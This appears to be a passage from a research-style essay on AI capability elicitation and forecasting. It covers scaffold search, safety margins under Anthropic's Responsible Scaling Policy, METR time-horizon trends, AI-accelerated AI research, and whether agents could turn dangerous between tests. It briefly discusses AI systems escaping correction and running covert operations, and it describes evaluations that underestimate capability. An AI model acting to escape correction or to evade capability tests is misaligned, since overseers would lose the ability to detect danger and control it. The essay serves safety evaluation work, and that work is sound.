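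The evolved scaffold also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. The model solved 19.0% of 200 tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. This is a concern for safety tests, because a scaffold developed with one model tripled another model's score. However, part of the gain came from removing an obstacle in the original scaffold, which was deliberately crude. Its editing tool could only show or replace whole files, and one of the improvements was to let the model edit a few lines at a time.

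Several differences could explain why this search did so much better than the revisions on ARC-AGI-3. It made 80 attempts instead of two, and it could return to an older version when a change went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of older versions and always built on the latest one, the scaffolds improved less. They also chose the best scaffold partly by its score on the benchmark they reported, which favours versions that scored well by chance. Transfer between benchmarks was mixed. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench doubled the score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, which on 200 tasks could easily be chance.

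On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold only matched the best existing human-built open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On ARC-AGI-3, human-designed scaffolds were better for most models. Testing with the best existing scaffold therefore seems a safer guide to near-term gains than asking a model to improve its own. This may change as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's self-built scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the held-out games. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. A tester cannot know in advance which scaffold such an agent will use.

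### Is there an overhang?

Some AI safety researchers believe that models have a large "overhang" of unused ability. They point out that people discovered most of GPT-3's abilities only after its release, as they learned to prompt it. Companies now put more effort into building the next model than into finding the limits of the current one. If the overhang is large, a model may pass a danger threshold well before any test shows it.

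Sceptics reply that developers have already brought out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. Reinforcement learning gives a model extensive practice at acting in a scaffold, so a better scaffold adds less. METR's comparisons of commercial and simple scaffolds fit this view. Current models also fail in ways that look like a lack of ability, such as misunderstanding an unfamiliar codebase. When an expert fixes such a failure by writing a detailed prompt, the expert has done some of the thinking. More computation per task can help, but sceptics expect it to yield perhaps 6 to 12 months of progress at a price few would pay.

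One way to test the disagreement is to check whether an older model with the best possible help can match a newer one. This apparently happens on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scores 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold, and the older Sol and Opus 5 score about the same on the public games with elaborate scaffolds. This supports the overhang view on that benchmark, although the two sets of games may differ and the older models needed human engineers. On ordinary software tasks, where developers have trained their models heavily, the scaffold comparisons suggest a much smaller overhang.

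Sceptics have proposed a way to bound the gap on messier work, such as running a small business, where success is hard to check and models have probably had less practice. A tester could assume that, with better elicitation, the model would do as well on this work as on the tasks it trained on. This is a sensible precaution against poor prompts and scaffolds, but it assumes that training has already brought out the model's ability on those tasks. The gains from reasoning training showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. Trying better scaffolds cannot show how much a model would gain from a training method that no one has discovered yet.

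### Working out a safety margin

Developers can turn these estimates into a rule by using a safety margin. If a score of D would be dangerous, and later improvements could raise the score by as much as G points, the developer should act once a test score reaches D − G. The hard part is choosing G, which depends on what was done to the model before the test.

METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4 illustrate this. The success rate was 5% for the base model, 30% after post-training, and 38% when METR's best scaffold was added. Suppose a success rate of 35% would be dangerous. A developer that expects later scaffolds to add 8 points should then act when a model reaches 27%. The post-trained model would trigger this rule at 30%, correctly, since the scaffold raised it above 35%.

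The base model scored 5% and passed with 22 points to spare, but the same model later reached 38%. The margin failed because it allowed for a better scaffold but not for post-training. Covering both would take a margin of 33 points, so the developer would have to act at a score of 2%, which almost any model with some capability would reach.

Measuring gains as ratios does not solve the problem. METR's scaffold multiplied the post-trained model's odds of success by about 1.4. The same multiplier would raise the base model's success rate only from 5% to 7%.

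A test of an untuned model is therefore a poor basis for a limit, and the developer should post-train the model as an agent before testing it. The margin then has to cover only later gains. This smaller margin is still uncertain because the true scaffold gain could have been as large as 16 points. A cautious developer would therefore act at 19%, though even that makes no allowance for reasoning training.

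### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard such margins are to apply. The 2023 version had two safeguards against underestimating a model. According to Davidson and colleagues, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the warning level as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in seven independent attempts, so the 10% threshold allows for someone who can try several times and recognise a success.

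The other safeguard was a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. An October 2024 review in Anthropic's log of updates (Anthropic, 2026) found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. The company explained that its techniques could not confidently predict one. A sixfold buffer is also narrow if it has to cover improvements other than scale. Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues collected were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so one or two could use up the buffer.

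The same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. But the longer interval also gives users more time to find improvements that the last test missed.

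Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* rely more on judgement. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month.

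The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a report on the risks of all publicly deployed models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither trigger mentions a new scaffold for a model that is already public. The regular reports should cover such a change, but possibly not for several months.

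The policy gives little detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet be specific, and instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. For the most serious biological and chemical risks, it recommends that this argument also cover weights that someone has stolen and modified. That is the right case to consider, since a thief can keep improving a model long after its developer has stopped testing it. But the argument can be no more reliable than its estimate of what further training could add. A fixed numerical margin would at least let outsiders check whether the developer had kept to it.

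GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Such a commitment protects people only if tests detect that level in time, so the tests need a margin for improvements in tools and training that nobody has yet made.

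## Have these jumps bent the trend, and what does that do to forecasts of dangerous agency?

A safety margin has to cover the improvement in agents before the next test. Developers can estimate that improvement from past results if it is steady, but jumps may make those results badly misleading. Progress on several measures of AI capability sped up during 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. The clearest evidence points to a one-off jump, with faster progress since.

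### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula

P(correct) = σ(a · (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the models and questions together puts two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

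Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The reasoning trend line also started higher. On the day o1-mini came out, it was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning line's pace. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, when the non-reasoning line would have reached only about 144. The initial jump accounts for roughly a quarter of that difference, and the reasoning line's steeper slope accounts for the rest.

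Epoch AI's April 2026 report tested this pattern against seven other curves, including ones that accelerate continuously. It fitted each curve to the early data, then measured how well the curve predicted the next six months. Across the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, a pair of straight lines predicted best overall, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. On any single measure, several accelerating curves did about as well. The data therefore support a speed-up much more strongly than they support a particular forecast.

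The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setup. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the Capabilities Index at April 2024, five months before o1, with progress 90% faster afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The scores of non-reasoning models make the earlier date plausible. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later, but GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. Their average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly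 flat year with one in which the frontier rose by 11 points. These scores are uncertain by several points, but some of the acceleration may have begun before models wrote long chains of thought.

The index shows no clear sign of a second acceleration. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. By 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had scored higher than Fable 5, although the trend line had risen to about 165. The trend line reaches 168.8 in early December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for a new frontier model.

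Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure gives every unit of improvement the same meaning. If a model's test score rises from 50% to 90% and then to 99%, the first gain is 40 points and the second is only 9. In log-odds, the second gain is slightly larger (2.4 against 2.2). The scale doesn't affect when an agent passes a fixed level, but it does affect forecasts of that date, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

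### How fast do time horizons double?

The time horizon has a more concrete unit, but its growth rate depends on which models and tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The last column of the table extends each new trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Implied horizon at end of 2026 |
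|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 122 hours |

The first row uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for both task sets, because METR did not retest those models. The other rows show a faster trend on the new tasks, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. On the new tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and the estimate from the older tasks lies just outside it.

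The long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. The new set has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times to account for failed attempts and tasks that few people had tried. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

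An error of that kind shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so it barely affects the doubling time. But it does change the forecast of when agents will reach a given horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by about five months. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time itself could change.

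### Slower progress where feedback is unclear

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which also makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update on newer models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on a set with much longer and more open-ended tasks, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement.

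In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the WeirdML finding and the narrow gains of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But they measure how well models perform, not how fast that is changing, so judgement could be improving quickly from a low starting point. METR's earlier work in other domains found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

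Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is enormous. He compares METR-style time horizons with new data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam converts Capabilities Index scores into time horizons and estimates that the best model available on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

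This is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can take over, but the ratios probably exaggerate the gap in ability. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation well beyond the range METR considers reliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, no agent can complete more than 80% of them, and every agent's 80% horizon will be close to zero. The same agent will have a much longer horizon on a benchmark whose designers have removed such tasks.

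### Separating the causes

Epoch AI notes that within a few months around September 2024, developers increased the computation used for each answer, did more reinforcement learning, and released models that write out their reasoning. It calls the change a "reasoning" split for convenience, but acknowledges that its data cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the other changes.

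More computation per answer probably explains much of the initial jump. In Epoch AI's earlier comparison, reasoning training was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and longer thinking accounted for about half of that gain. More computation can also steepen the trend if agents use more tokens every year. METR checks that each model has a large enough token budget, so its trend includes any growth in the computation that agents can use productively.

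Testing models that must answer immediately helps separate the effect of reasoning from other improvements. Time horizons without chain of thought doubled about once a year up to April 2026, while METR's horizons for agents, which can reason at length, have doubled about four times a year since 2024. If the tasks are roughly comparable, most of the growth in agents' horizons since 2024 came from what models do with extra steps, and the rest from what they can do in a single pass.

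GPT-6 Astra then rose well above the trend for answers without chain of thought. Longer written reasoning can't explain that result, because the model wasn't allowed any. A better or larger pretrained model could explain it, as could training that moved some of the reasoning into the model's internal computation. One model above the trend line is not enough to tell which explanation is right or to establish a new trend.

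There is separate evidence that pretraining improved. Researchers measure this by the model's loss or the related perplexity, both of which fall as the model gets better at predicting text. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's perplexity data broke from their earlier trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index, MCI, did not. In a lightly reviewed note, three METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text but benefit less from a long chain of thought, leaving its overall score near the trend. This would also explain why an improvement in pretraining shows up most clearly when the model has to answer immediately.

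Scaffolds are harder to separate because METR does not hold them fixed. It tries several on a small set of tasks and picks a suitable one for each model, so better scaffolds can raise the trend along with better models. However, a change of scaffold does not seem to explain the faster trend in Time Horizon 1.1. For that version, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks, but on the new tasks, the three models METR tested in both programs had nearly the same horizons in each.

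A jump in usefulness can leave an index close to its trend. Engineers noticed in the winter of 2025–26 that coding agents had started to work, yet Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.2 Pro in December both scored within about a point of Epoch AI's trend line. METR's time horizons rose more, from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in November and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, although the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

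The index may have missed improvements in the software that engineers were using. Another possible explanation is that errors compound over many steps, so a steady improvement in reliability can suddenly make long tasks practical. In either case, the engineers' experience was real, but it is weak evidence that the underlying models had jumped.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI agents could also be accelerating progress by helping to build their successors. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff worked inside Anthropic and studied its internal data. The assessment involved more than eleven weeks of work and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot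 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and acknowledged that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If so, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and other causes for about 0.2. Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

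This would be a further acceleration, because the earlier period already included the first reasoning models. The acceleration is not obvious across the whole industry. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, and the frontier of Epoch AI's index has followed a straight line.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on Anthropic alone. Its models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, or 1.7 times as much. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower. Anthropic does seem to have sped up, but it may partly have been catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was about 5 points below the industry's trend line and Fable 5 was on it. METR suggests two other explanations for the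 gap between its estimates. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suggested that it shows a large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The combination resembles Epoch AI's account of reasoning models in 2024, but a larger model would count as an increase in scale. A few points can fit both a jump with a moderate acceleration and a larger acceleration with no jump.

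Two other estimates suggest that AI help is substantial, but they don't show how much it speeds up the field. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal. Kwa (2026) calculated from an eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. That calculation assumes that a line of code was worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

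Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers two possible causes of the speed-up. AI may have increased the amount of research done, or reinforcement learning may have made each unit of research more productive. Both bring the automation of AI research closer, but they support different parts of a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. A large contribution from AI labour is evidence that better models add a lot of research, while easier progress from reinforcement learning is evidence that more research produces better models. Progress could still slow if experiments run short of computing power, although Davidson notes that a twofold speed-up has already happened without that bottleneck appearing.

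Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked for acceleration outside benchmarks. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 8x in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3x to 4x, so their combined growth would accelerate as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew faster. Progress at the frontier of AI capabilities can accelerate for the same reason when it is measured across several companies' models.

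### How have dated forecasts done?

Forecasters have erred in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) reviews arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year. In that scenario, time horizons might have reached 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly every 210 days historically, but without any very large jump.

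*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, also looked too fast that summer. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter pointed out that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the scenario's accelerating curve reached 4 hours by the end of the year. Another noted that SWE-bench scores were about 75%, while the scenario had them reaching 85% by the end of August.

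Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, made the opposite error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she recounts predicting on 14 January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra raised her estimate for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

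Her two forecasts are close to the first and last rows of the table of doubling times. She started from the long-run trend and added a little in case the recent trend was faster, then moved to something close to the trend since 2024. The revision shows how much a forecast depends on the period used to estimate the trend. A forecaster who weights every year since 2019 equally will react slowly to a real change, but one who relies on the latest few models will sometimes mistake noise for a new trend.

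METR's January task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can use it to score Cotra's revised forecast properly. Cotra herself says that horizons of several weeks may not mean much, since people usually divide work of that length into smaller pieces.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November update still found exponential improvement on some tasks, so the slowdown had not clearly arrived. *AI 2027* now looks better on the speed of AI research and worse on the length of tasks agents can finish alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges from METR's findings at Anthropic that the acceleration of research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds the scenario's task lengths more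 than 100 times too long for work inside OpenAI and Google.

### Extrapolating from compute or from performance

Forecasters can relate past scores to training compute and then estimate how much compute developers will use. Compute is partly predictable because it depends on chips, power and money. But a forecast of this kind would have missed the jump to reasoning models, because reasoning training improved results by far more than its share of training compute would suggest. Compute-based forecasts therefore also have to estimate how much training methods will improve, and the result can depend mostly on that estimate.

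The other approach extrapolates directly from past performance. It accounts for better methods and scaffolds without anyone having to identify them, as long as they keep arriving at about the same rate. It failed in 2024 because that rate changed. Extending the index trend for non-reasoning models gives 144 for June 2026, 18 points below the actual frontier. METR's seven-month doubling time, applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, implies a horizon of about 3.4 hours a year later, but METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

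Performance trends have been a better guide than compute within a period, but compute can help show when a period is likely to end. For example, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that accuracy on OpenAI's charts for o1 rose half as steeply with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute as with the logarithm of the compute used per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could afford large increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, but another tenfold increase is very expensive once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining.

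Ord's argument is a good reason not to expect another large gain for little compute from just scaling the 2024 method. It is less convincing as a forecast of a general slowdown, since developers can also improve the method, the training tasks or the pretrained model. Epoch AI's index rose at a steady rate before and after GPT-5, which suggests that such improvements were enough to sustain progress until at least mid-2026.

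### Could an agent become dangerous between two tests?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a sharp transition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing their abilities, so they can't know beforehand which system will become dangerous. When safety methods fail on weak systems, developers can learn from the failures, but the methods have to work the first time a system is strong enough to escape correction.

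The move to reasoning models is the best evidence that an unforeseen change in training can matter this much. Before o1-mini, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 130.0. O1-mini scored 136.6, and the full o1 reached 142.7 three months later. On the earlier trend, models would not have reached that score until 2026. A developer that had based its safety margin on the previous year's progress could easily have used up that margin with one new training method.

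The record since then fits a more gradual view. The next eleven models to set a new high on the index each beat the previous best by 0.3 to 3.2 points. These gains include the period when, as ryan_greenblatt notes, developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and did several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. More frequent releases make each step smaller, but they also give testers more chances to see what is coming. If dangerous agency depends on many abilities that improve separately, jumps in some will tend to average out, leaving a fast trend that developers can observe.

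That average can hide larger jumps at individual companies. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, released twelve days apart, scored 157.7 and 162.5. The industry's frontier rose by less than a point, because an OpenAI model had already reached 161.7. For Anthropic's safety staff, the relevant change was nearly 5 points, about as large as the gap between the two trend lines in September 2024. Developers also use models internally before release, so public release dates do not show when a dangerous ability first appeared.

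A smooth trend can also cross a threshold with little warning. If time horizons double every 89 days, they grow about fourfold in six months. Suppose an agent became dangerous once it could complete 100-hour tasks half the time. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, the three METR trends would reach that level in December 2026, June 2027 or March 2028. A developer that assumed the slowest trend could predict the date more than a year too late, even if progress never jumped.

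Cotra describes how the consequences could change abruptly even if agents' abilities did not. A year-long software project usually consists of many shorter tasks, so agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any length. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and detailed records would keep their work coordinated. The change could come from a better scaffold rather than a better model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely could itself be a two-month task. She is unsure how far it will go, but thinks it might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects.

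Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a threshold can be hard to recognise even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and published that judgement in November. The models may have crossed the threshold during ordinary progress while people disagreed about where it lay, so the case supports neither a sudden jump nor the idea that gradual progress will be easy to observe.

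The evidence also has different implications for different dangers. METR's task set includes cybersecurity, where an attack either works or fails and reinforcement learning can use the result. Trends on checkable tasks are therefore directly relevant to hacking, and a new scaffold could quickly combine skills that models already have. Running a long covert operation would require judging people, coping with slow feedback and choosing worthwhile goals. Models still seem weaker at these tasks, which makes them less likely to gain the ability suddenly but also leaves developers with fewer good tests for detecting it.
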